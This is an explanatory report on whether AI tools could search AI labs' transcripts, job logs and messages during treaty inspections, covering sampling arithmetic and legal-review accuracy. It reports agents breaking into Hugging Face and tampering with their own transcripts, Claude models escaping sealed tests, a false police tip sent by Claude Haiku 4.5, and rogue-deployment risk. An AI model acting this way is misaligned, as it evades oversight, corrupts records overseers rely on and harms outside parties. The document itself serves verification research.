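# Using AI Tools to Search AI Lab Records During Treaty Inspections

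## What inspectors would be looking for in an AI lab's records

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Agents do much of this work. They are language models that can edit files, run programs and start new jobs over many steps without waiting for a person. Some researchers want governments to limit the practice by international agreement. Each side would then need a way to check the other's compliance, and several proposals involve sending inspectors to read the records that AI labs already keep. It is unclear whether inspectors could get through those records without an AI model to search them, and harder to say whether they could rely on a model built by a party to the agreement.

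The host is the state or lab whose records the inspectors read. The inspecting party is the state or treaty body that sends the inspectors. A sifting tool is software, now usually a language model with some code around it, that picks out records for inspectors to read.

### Why some want a limit

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gathered the labs' own figures on how far automation has gone. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, AI systems wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The supervision figure matters more for a treaty than the code figure, because the worry is about research that nobody is directing, regardless of who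 writes the code.

The worry rests on a feedback loop in which better AI adds to the research workforce, which then builds better AI. But each advance tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two effects as a number, r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

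Several obstacles could slow or prevent a software-driven explosion in AI progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may resist automation. Experiments also need compute, meaning processing power on specialised chips. It is unclear whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not set off an explosion. Because experiments occupy chips and this use leaves traces, inspectors might be able to check whether a lab is complying with a treaty limit on experiments.

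### Policy in late 2026

No treaty limits automated AI research, and no state has a right to inspect another state's AI labs. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their only request was that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter's premise is that these tools do not exist yet, and a workable inspection method would be one of them.

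The White House Accord, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on September 29, is domestic and voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The controls concern model safety, including whether models get into digital systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline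 for external auditor*. An auditor under the Accord might read some of the same logs as a treaty inspector, but the company hires the auditor, and the published commitments don't limit how much of its research a company may automate.

Treaty text exists only as a proposal. Article IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a Research Controls division develop and run checks on banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, from whistleblowers and interviews to automated code review, using a draft agreement of this kind as a framework. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that chip controls would not be enough because progress would continue through better algorithms and data. He leaves open which research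 an agreement should ban.

### What the records can show

It is hard to say what a record proves without a rule to check it against, so this report uses an invented treaty rule and an invented lab as an illustration throughout. The rule forbids AI agents from designing and launching capability experiments above a set compute limit without human direction. A capability experiment is one meant to make models more capable, as opposed to safer. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes similar limits, such as capping how long agents may work alone and barring AIs from starting training runs. The lab holds 10 million agent transcripts from the inspected period.

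To prove a violation, an inspector has to show that the experiment aimed at capabilities, that it exceeded the limit, that an agent both designed and launched it, and that no person directed the agent. The inspector will probably need more than one kind of record to prove all four.

Inspectors would naturally start with job records, which come from the software that assigns a lab's chips to jobs. These records typically show which account submitted a job, when it started and ended, and how many chips it used. An inspector can estimate the compute used by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and by each chip's actual operations per second. For example, eight H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), each running at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second, perform 10^21 operations in three to four days.

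Scher cites a finding by Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. A compute limit far above this level would not cover much of the useful research. If the limit were close to this level, it would cover many small jobs, and inspectors would still have to notice when a host had split one large experiment into several small ones.

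AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors check whether the jobs using the most compute are capabilities research. Job records alone cannot show this. Experiment logs are more useful because they contain a run's settings, the measurements taken during it, and often a note on what the researcher hoped to learn. Scores on general coding tests, for example, would point to capabilities research more than measurements of resistance to manipulation would, though some runs will track both.

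Code history is the sequence of changes to a lab's software, each with a time, an author and usually an approver. It can reveal a new training method even when the experiment has an uninformative name in the log. It is weaker evidence of who had the idea. Where AI writes most of the approved code, an inspector can learn very little from an agent's name on a change, because the agent may have been carrying out a researcher's detailed plan.

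To answer that question, the inspector needs agent transcripts. A transcript records the instructions, visible reasoning, actions and results of one agent session. It can show an agent choosing a hypothesis, writing the configuration file and submitting the job, and whether a person intervened between those steps. However, an agent under investigation may have influenced its own transcript. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, each meant to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

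Internal messages may hold the only evidence that a human directed an agent's work. If a researcher told a colleague in a chat channel which experiment to run next, and the colleague passed a one-line version to the agent, the transcript would look like a violation to an inspector who hadn't read the chat. Conversely, a manager's message telling staff to let the agents pick the next month's experiments would make thousands of transcripts suspicious, even if each looked harmless on its own. Messages would also expose inspectors to more information unrelated to the treaty, such as salaries and illnesses, than any other type of record.

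Inspectors could also use the same records to check totals for the whole lab. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and the gap between the oversight a lab needs and the oversight it achieves. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Inspectors could use such totals to detect that a lab has drifted towards unsupervised research, but not to identify which experiment broke the rule. A sifting tool is useful mainly for finding particular cases.

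These searches cover only labs that have declared themselves and opened their files. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for any agreement on AI research, and a search of a declared lab's records will find one only if the records mention it. Even at a declared lab, inspectors see only what the lab recorded and kept. As one remedy, Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of the lab's code, preserved for later audit, which would make it harder to alter the code's history before an inspection.

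### Three ways of bringing AI into an inspection

Whole-Lab Inspection, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, is the most recent full argument for reading lab records. It proposes that inspectors from the United States and China work inside each other's leading labs, with physical access to the premises and read-only access to company communications, worklogs, code repositories and data on chip use. According to the commentary, much of the monitoring is already in place, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and constantly save logs of experiments and jobs. Its one sentence on using AI for inspections says that inspectors "might direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted external AIs", to look through the data for possible violations and pass them on for further review.

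The commentary's main claim is that low-tech inspection is sufficient and that a slowdown needs no new invention. It treats the loss of trade secrets as tolerable because states can already steal them. The main claim is in some tension with the suggestion about AI agents. If inspectors can cover the files themselves, AI is a convenience they can do without when they distrust it. Otherwise, the whole scheme depends on a tool that the commentary discusses in only one sentence, and one version of that tool belongs to the lab under inspection.

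*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers AI as a way to keep a host's data secret. In "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", an AI system would handle the host's sensitive data and output only a result that is safe to share. The name is borrowed loosely from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart rated the idea as of medium feasibility and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop. They cautioned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy, and that models would need to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model ignore its rules. They also listed a narrower use, sorting through large amounts of data for violations, which they valued for protecting privacy and adding to the supply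 of labour.

By 2026 Scher had set out a more specific role for the AI, which would screen all of a high-risk lab's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings that bear on compliance. Inspectors would have to be sure that the review happens every time it should, and that the AI is competent, hard to jailbreak and not trying to sabotage the inspection. Scher nonetheless judges automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations, with people called in only when needed.

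A 2026 working draft on compute verification goes furthest towards removing people from inspections. Devices on the host's network would record the traffic of its AI machines and send the inspecting party only hashes, short codes that commit the host to the data without revealing them. The inspecting party could later pick a random sample and require the host to feed the original data into a sealed computing environment on the host's premises, where each side would check results on computers it trusts. Programs there, including "inspector agents", would interpret the data, for example to judge what a model was being used for. The draft proposes eliminating manual inspection where possible, to protect confidentiality and because the system would have to screen millions of workloads a day, but it does not specify which software should make these judgements.

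Besides its view of human labour, this draft differs from Whole-Lab Inspection in where its evidence comes from. The data are captured as they cross the network, so a host cannot alter them afterwards as it might alter a log. The host must also keep the data, so inspectors can search them again with better software, and a cheater has to evade tools that nobody has built yet. This approach requires a good deal of engineering, whereas Whole-Lab Inspection could start with the files and systems that labs have now.

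### What the case for a sifting tool assumes

The case for letting an AI tool search the hypothetical lab's 10 million transcripts, and the related logs, code and messages, depends on a series of premises. Inspectors don't need the tool if people can do the reading. But if people can't, and one of the later premises is false, inspectors need a tool they have no good reason to trust.

1. The records are too many for people to review well enough in the time an inspection allows, even by reading samples.
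2. An AI tool finds most of the records that matter without burying inspectors in false alarms, and inspectors can measure what it misses.
3. Someone can get from a suspicious record to a sound judgement that the lab broke the rule.
4. The tool works as honestly against its maker, or its maker's government, as against anyone else.
5. Rival states can agree on a tool, or on a way to live with using different ones.
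6. The tool holds up when a host, or a host's agents, write records in order to mislead it.
7. Inspectors know enough about AI research, and about the tool, to direct it and to notice when it is wrong.

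## Whether people could review the records without AI

People could check some versions of the invented rule without AI. If violations are common, inspectors could find them by reading a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts. If the compute limit is high, they could look at every job above it. Neither method would reliably find a small research programme hidden under a low limit, which is probably the kind of cheating that treaty parties would fear most.

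### How long the reading would take

Suppose an inspector needs 40 minutes to read one agent transcript, work out whether the agent designed and launched an experiment, and look for signs that a person directed it. At that rate, 10 million transcripts would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,700 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. The 40-minute figure is a guess, and some sessions would take much longer to review. In an assessment from September 2026, Anthropic describes security-test runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

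Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at about 100. That many inspectors would need 37 years to read this one lab's transcripts. In a month of eight-hour days, they could read 24,000 transcripts, or 0.24% of the collection. To finish in that month, they would have to read each transcript in less than six seconds. Even at five minutes per transcript instead of 40, the reading would take 460 person-years.

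Ten million is a realistic figure. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its September assessment, including records from training and the logs of agents working under other agents.

A treaty body could hire more readers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report a figure of $80,000 to $130,000 a year for each international inspector, so 3,700 of them would cost between $300 million and $480 million a year. Governments could afford that. Finding 3,700 people able to follow machine learning experiments would be harder, and persuading a host to let all of them read its secrets would be harder still.

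Arms inspectors have worked through a large archive by hand before. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was dismantling those programmes, to a farm where they said Kamel had hidden boxes of documents. The boxes held more than half a million pages, many in Arabic, as well as microfiches, computer disks and videotapes. Inspectors sorted the material by subject, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took the nuclear papers. The agency was still using them in its 1997 account of Iraq's nuclear programme, though the reading may have finished earlier. At two minutes a page, half a million pages would take about nine person-years to read.

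The invented lab's transcripts would take about 400 times as long to review as the Iraqi boxes. An inspector could also learn something from almost any of the boxes, because they came from the weapons programmes themselves, whereas most of the lab's transcripts would record agents fixing bugs and formatting data.

### Reading a random sample

Inspectors may not have to read everything. If a share p of the transcripts reveal a violation, the probability that n randomly chosen transcripts include none of these is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, inspectors need this probability to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, they need a sample of roughly 3/p transcripts, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

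| Violating transcripts among 10 million | Share | Transcripts to read | Reading time at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 300 | 200 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 20,000 hours (11 person-years) |
| 50 | 0.0005% | 600,000 | 400,000 hours (about 220 person-years) |

Five inspectors could read 300 transcripts in a week, enough to catch a lab that ignored the rule as a matter of policy. Anthropic's figure of 26% for research done with only high-level supervision is a share of work, not of transcripts. But if even 2.6% of a lab's transcripts showed such research, inspectors would need to read only about 115. Sampling would also benefit the host, which would expose a few hundred transcripts instead of all of them.

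A small group of agents working on one training method for a few weeks might leave only 50 relevant transcripts. To have a good chance of finding one, inspectors would need to read 600,000 transcripts, which would occupy an entire organization the size of the OPCW for more than two years.

Anthropic's records contain examples of events this rare. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off and got into a real organisation's systems. Someone reading runs at random would have needed to read about 55,000, or two-fifths of the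 total, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. (The 3/p rule gives 70,000 because it overstates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the collection.) These were break-ins during security tests, so they don't show how rare treaty violations would be.

Repeated inspections improve the odds of finding a violation if it continues. A hundred inspectors who read 24,000 transcripts in a month have an 11% chance of drawing at least one of the 50 that show a violation. If the lab produced another 10 million transcripts every month, again including 50 with violations, a year of inspections would raise the chance to 76%, but the whole inspectorate would have to spend that year at one lab.

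An 11% chance of detection might still deter a host. A purely calculating host will cheat if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. At 11%, the penalty has to be about nine times the gain to deter it. Other states could perhaps threaten that much over a slightly better coding model, but it is hard to think of a penalty nine times as large as a decisive lead in AI.

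The formula also assumes that readers recognise every violation they read. If they miss half, they need a sample twice as large. This is a serious problem for the invented rule, because the evidence that a person directed an agent may be in a chat message that the reader of the transcript never sees.

Finally, inspectors need a complete list to draw from. Anthropic's July review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to find the runs that could have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while compiling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. No sample of the 141,006 runs, however large, would have included the January incident. Anthropic wanted to find everything, whereas a treaty inspector might face a host that had shortened the list on purpose. Inspectors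 could check for this by comparing the number of transcripts with the compute the lab uses to run models internally, which AI Frontiers suggests they monitor anyway.

### Starting with the largest jobs

A random sample gives a two-minute test the same chance of being reviewed as a month-long training run. AI Frontiers suggests starting with the runs that used the most compute, which inspectors can identify from job records.

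For some treaty limits, triage would make the reading manageable without AI. The number of jobs above the limit can't be larger than the lab's total compute divided by the limit. If the invented lab ran 100,000 H100 chips all year at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

If the treaty sets the limit at 10^23 operations, at most 12,600 jobs can exceed it. At 40 minutes each, reviewing them would take 8,400 hours, or just over two working weeks for 100 inspectors. If the limit is 10^21, up to 1.26 million jobs could exceed it, and reviewing them would take 470 person-years. The real numbers would be lower in both cases, because much of a lab's compute goes to a few very large training runs and to running models for customers.

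Whether inspectors need an AI tool to sift the records depends partly on where negotiators set the compute limit. People could do the checking themselves if the limit were high, but Barnett found that many innovations took little compute, which is a reason to set it low.

Inspectors can also combine triage with sampling. In monetary unit sampling, financial auditors give every dollar in the accounts the same chance of selection, so a large invoice is more likely to be picked than a small one. Inspectors could do the same with units of compute. If the 50 violating transcripts launched jobs that together used 2% of the lab's compute, about 150 draws would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of those jobs, compared with 600,000 draws if every transcript had the same chance of selection. If the 50 transcripts launched only small jobs, the method would give no such advantage and could easily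 do worse than a plain random sample.

A host could respond by splitting a large experiment into small jobs. Inspectors could partly counter this by adding up the compute for each account, project or code version instead of looking at single jobs. But the host chooses the account and project names. An agent may also submit jobs through a researcher's account, and a filter for jobs launched by agents would then miss the ones inspectors want.

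For thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. They could check compliance with the treaty without reading the factory's paperwork because a missile is large and had to pass through the gate. Similarly, a big training run has to go through the software that assigns chips to jobs, where it is hard to miss, but an experiment that needs eight chips for four days looks like thousands of others.

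Tips from people could also narrow the search. If an employee told inspectors which team to look at, and that team had produced 20,000 transcripts including all 50 violations, a random sample of 1,200 would be enough. Ten inspectors could read those in two weeks. A treaty can encourage tips and protect the people who give them, but inspectors can't count on getting one.

### Searching for words

Competition authorities already search company records under time pressure. European Commission officials arrive unannounced at firms they suspect of running a cartel, and can search servers, laptops and phones. According to the Commission's explanatory note on its inspections, they may use their own forensic software to copy and index the data. They then run keyword searches and read the results. If time runs out, they can take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and continue the search there,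 and the company's representatives are invited to attend. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice accepted the practice of continuing searches in Brussels, in cases brought by the cable makers Nexans and Prysmian.

The Commission makes up for a short visit by taking data away. Inspectors from a rival state are unlikely to be allowed to take a copy of a lab's files home, though the host might agree to a longer stay and a sealed room on its own territory. Keyword searches also work fairly well in cartel cases, because officials can start with the names of competitors and their sales staff.

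Keyword searches can leave people far too confident about what they have found. In a classic study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron examined how well searches worked for lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers had a searchable database of about 40,000 documents (350,000 pages) and wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of their requests. Paralegals who knew the system ran the searches and revised them until the lawyers were satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge their relevance, without telling them where the samples came from. On average, the searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

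About 79% of the documents the searches retrieved were relevant. This may explain the lawyers' confidence, since most of what they saw was useful and they did not see the documents the searches missed.

Much of the problem was vocabulary. The lawsuit concerned an accident, but some of the people writing about it had called it an event, an incident or a situation, so searchers who thought of one word missed documents that used another. This was a single case, searched with 1980s software, and a modern search engine can handle synonyms and spelling mistakes better. It would still have trouble with a lab's internal messages, because researchers use code names and a Chinese lab's staff may switch between Chinese and English in one conversation. A manager who writes "let it pick the next ones" may be breaking the treaty without using any word an inspector would think to search for.

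Keywords work much better when a violation has to leave a fixed piece of text behind. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in September 2026, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). A model that broke into an outside system would almost certainly have left one of these in its transcript. For the invented rule, inspectors could likewise search for the command that submits a job and exclude every session in which an agent launched nothing.

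The filter removed 98% of Anthropic's transcripts and left 9.2 million. At 40 minutes each, people would need 3,400 years of work to read them, almost as long as the invented lab's entire collection would take. Anthropic had Claude search the 9.2 million transcripts, and the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

A search for job commands could leave inspectors with a similar problem. It would find the sessions in which agents launched experiments, but no fixed phrase shows whether an agent chose its own hypothesis or a person told it what to test. A person or an AI tool would have to read those sessions to find out.

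### How labs review their own records

Anthropic and OpenAI know their own systems and have unrestricted access to their files, yet both use models to screen the transcripts of agents that work inside the company. Employees look mainly at what the models flag. This is limited evidence that people couldn't review the records without AI, because a company has to weigh the cost of monitoring against other uses of its money, and a treaty body might be willing to pay for more human reading.

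There are also signs that the labs' monitoring leaves gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally. It examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. Opportunity here means that an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Outsiders can't check all of the evidence for this conclusion, because the companies could redact what they had shared or withdraw without public notice.

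Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) shows how long a single transcript can go unnoticed. It covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data behind an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

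The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, and on July 18 it used the form to send a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had a copy of the tip the whole time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, and that the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them.

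Nobody had searched for the incidents before July, which probably contributed to the delay along with the number of transcripts. Anthropic found its first three within a day of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April. Treaty inspectors would arrive with a particular rule to check, which might give them an advantage over a company that waits for something to seem wrong.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also reports that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than its automated checks could vet them. A person had to decide about each environment the checks picked out, and faults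 accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

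## How AI-assisted review works and how its misses are measured

Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings that software had raised about training environments. An AI-assisted review can miss a record at several steps, including those done by people, so inspectors would need to measure what the whole process misses. Lawyers have long experience with this problem. In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, and legal teams have used machine learning to find them for more than a decade.

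### From a treaty rule to a list of flags

The first step is to write the rule as criteria that a reader can apply to a single record. In the invented rule, for example, "human direction" could mean a researcher who specifies one experiment, approves a list of twenty, or types "carry on". The criteria have to specify which of these count, preferably with examples. They can also be broader than the rule. For example, inspectors could ask for every session in which an agent submitted a job and no person's instruction described the experiment, then check the compute and the purpose themselves.

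Next, inspectors collect the records and build a searchable index. For the invented lab, they would link each of the 10 million transcripts to the account that started the session, the jobs the agent launched and the code it changed. Files that fail to load at this stage drop out of the review unless somebody keeps a list of them.

People then label a first set of records by hand, usually a random sample plus some examples they already know to be relevant. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend testing the tool on a separate sample that nobody has used to train or adjust it. Otherwise the tool will look better than it is. They add that when the tool works from written instructions, the person who writes them shouldn't see the test sample.

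The tool now scores every record or answers questions about it, and flags some as possible violations. Inspectors rank the flagged records so the strongest candidates come first, and group them by project or account, because forty near-identical sessions from one project may need only one careful reading. People then read the flagged records, revise the criteria wherever the tool has gone wrong, and run it again. Once the criteria have settled, people read a random sample of the discarded records to estimate what the tool missed. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

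Losses compound when one stage of a review feeds the next. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives the example of a keyword search that finds 50% of the relevant documents, followed by a tool that finds 70% of those, for a combined 35%. Suppose inspectors at the invented lab kept only the sessions containing a job-submission command, and those sessions included 95% of the violations. If the tool flagged 80% of those violations and human readers recognised 90% of the flagged ones, the review would catch 68% of all violations.

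### Classifiers, language models and agents

Until recently, the tool in this process was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words and other features mark a relevant document and then scores the rest. In the early version, experts label a training set, and the program's scores become final once it matches their judgement well enough. In continuous active learning, people keep reviewing the highest-scoring documents, and the program learns from each answer, until they find few relevant ones.

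A classifier needs examples of the records it is meant to find. If 50 of the invented lab's 10 million transcripts show violations, a random first set of 2,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Inspectors could write mock violations to train the classifier, but it would flag records that resemble the mock ones.

A language model can start from written criteria instead. Lawyers already write review protocols for junior colleagues, which run from a few pages to dozens. *Beyond the Bar* tested GPT-4 with such a protocol in a live legal matter. The model reads each document alongside the protocol, gives an answer and can quote the passages behind it. A lawyer can change what the model looks for by editing a paragraph of the protocol. People still have to label a sample of documents to find out whether the model's answers are right.

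AI agents can also choose their own searches. Starting from one suspicious transcript, an agent could look up how much compute the job used, find the related code change and search the chat channels for the researcher's name. This suits the invented rule, because the evidence for a violation is spread across several kinds of record. But an agent may never open most of the collection, and a second agent run may run different searches. The agent Anthropic relied on to list its test runs missed a whole set of them. It would probably be safer to have a language model check every transcript against fixed criteria first, and then have agents follow up on the ones it flags.

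### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of relevant records that the tool finds. Precision is the share of flagged records that are relevant. The base rate is the share of all records that are relevant, and elusion is the share of discarded records that are relevant. Suppose 10,000 of the invented lab's transcripts are relevant and the tool flags 100,000.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
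|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Discarded | 2,000 | 9,898,000 | 9,900,000 |
| All transcripts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is 8,000 out of 100,000, or 8%. The base rate is 0.1% and elusion is 0.02%.

Reading the flagged items at 40 minutes each would take 37 person-years, compared with 3,700 for the whole collection. Inspectors could shorten the list by making the tool stricter, which would usually raise precision and lower recall.

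Low elusion is easy to mistake for high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, describe a collection of a million documents in which 100,000 are relevant. The review marks 100,000 documents as relevant, but 5% of the other 900,000 are relevant too, so elusion is 5%. The review has missed 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, and its recall is only 55%.

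Nobody knows the number of relevant records in a real inspection, so inspectors have to estimate recall from samples, which is hard when relevant records are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents, whatever the size of the collection. If 0.1% of transcripts were relevant, inspectors would have to read about 385,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many. If only 50 transcripts in the lab showed violations, inspectors could never find 385.

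### How accurate review has been in lawsuits

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known early comparison. It uses results from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Each team answered mock legal requests, such as one for documents about shredding. Law students or professional review lawyers separately judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. If a team appealed against a judgement, a senior lawyer made the final decision.

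Grossman and Cormack compared two teams' results on five requests with what the human reviewers would have achieved by reading everything. The teams averaged 76.7% recall, against 59.3% for the human reviewers, but this difference was not statistically significant. The teams' precision averaged 84.7%, against 31.7% for the human reviewers, and this difference was clearly significant. The teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection.

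Many of the human mistakes were plain oversights. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged that 65% were relevant under any reasonable reading and only 4% were debatable. One of the 65% was an email whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11 in the morning.

These results show what a skilled team could do, and may not be typical. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they expected them to show an advantage. One was from Cormack's university and used methods he had helped to develop. Neither team had anything like a modern language model. The university team adapted a spam filter, while the other team wrote many very narrow searches.

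In a June 2026 study, the law firm Redgrave tested a language model on a harder question. It searched 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt for evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded US drug-marketing and controlled-substance rules. Robert Keeling, who co-wrote the study, calls the collection deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's blog. One review used a language model with written instructions, and the other used continuous active learning with 24 human reviewers. Relativity makes both tools. An expert who had not seen either result then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

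When measured against the expert, the language model had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the older method had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. The sample contained so few relevant documents that the uncertainty ranges for recall are wide, at 78% to 94% for the language model and 52% to 75% for the older method. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, the language-model review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, and the older method took 1,123 hours.

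Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that the two reviews had done different tasks. In the active-learning review, a document counted as found only if a junior reviewer agreed it was relevant, whereas the language model's choices counted without that check. When Cormack and Grossman applied the check to both, recall was 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the language model. When they removed it from both, recall was 97.2% and 88%, respectively. But the 97.2% counts every relevant document that the active-learning software had shown to reviewers, and it had shown them about three-quarters of the collection.

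Cormack and Grossman also trained another classifier of the older kind on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels, and it roughly matched the language model. They developed this classifier's method, so they have a stake in the result, but it suggests that lawyers may not need a language model for a collection like this one.

The same conclusion is harder to draw for a treaty. About 7.3% of the Redgrave documents were relevant, which gave the classifier many examples to learn from. Even in the 2009 Enron exercise, the rarest topic made up 0.3% of the collection. Fifty violations in 10 million transcripts would be 600 times rarer than that. Inspectors would probably want to use a language model because it can start without examples, although neither study shows how well it would do.

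### When the check misses the mistake

The Redgrave study also exposed a weakness in the elusion test. The active-learning software sampled the documents it had discarded, found nothing relevant and reported 100% recall. Based on the expert's sample of the whole collection, recall was 64%. The software had shown most of the missing documents to people. Junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the elusion test could not detect these errors because it covered only documents that no person had read.

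The mismatch is not unique to Redgrave. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison on a real legal collection in which the elusion-only method overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five cases. In one case, it estimated recall at 91%, while a broader sample gave 55%. Syllo, a company that sells agent-based review, reported an estimated recall of 100% in several reviews in a press release carried by ChannelBiz. Such an estimate means little unless the reader knows where the sample came from.

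Inspectors can remedy this by sampling every place where a violation could end up: the records that a keyword filter removed, the records that the tool discarded, and the flags that human readers dismissed. Such a sample could have caught the kind of error that Anthropic's reviewers made.

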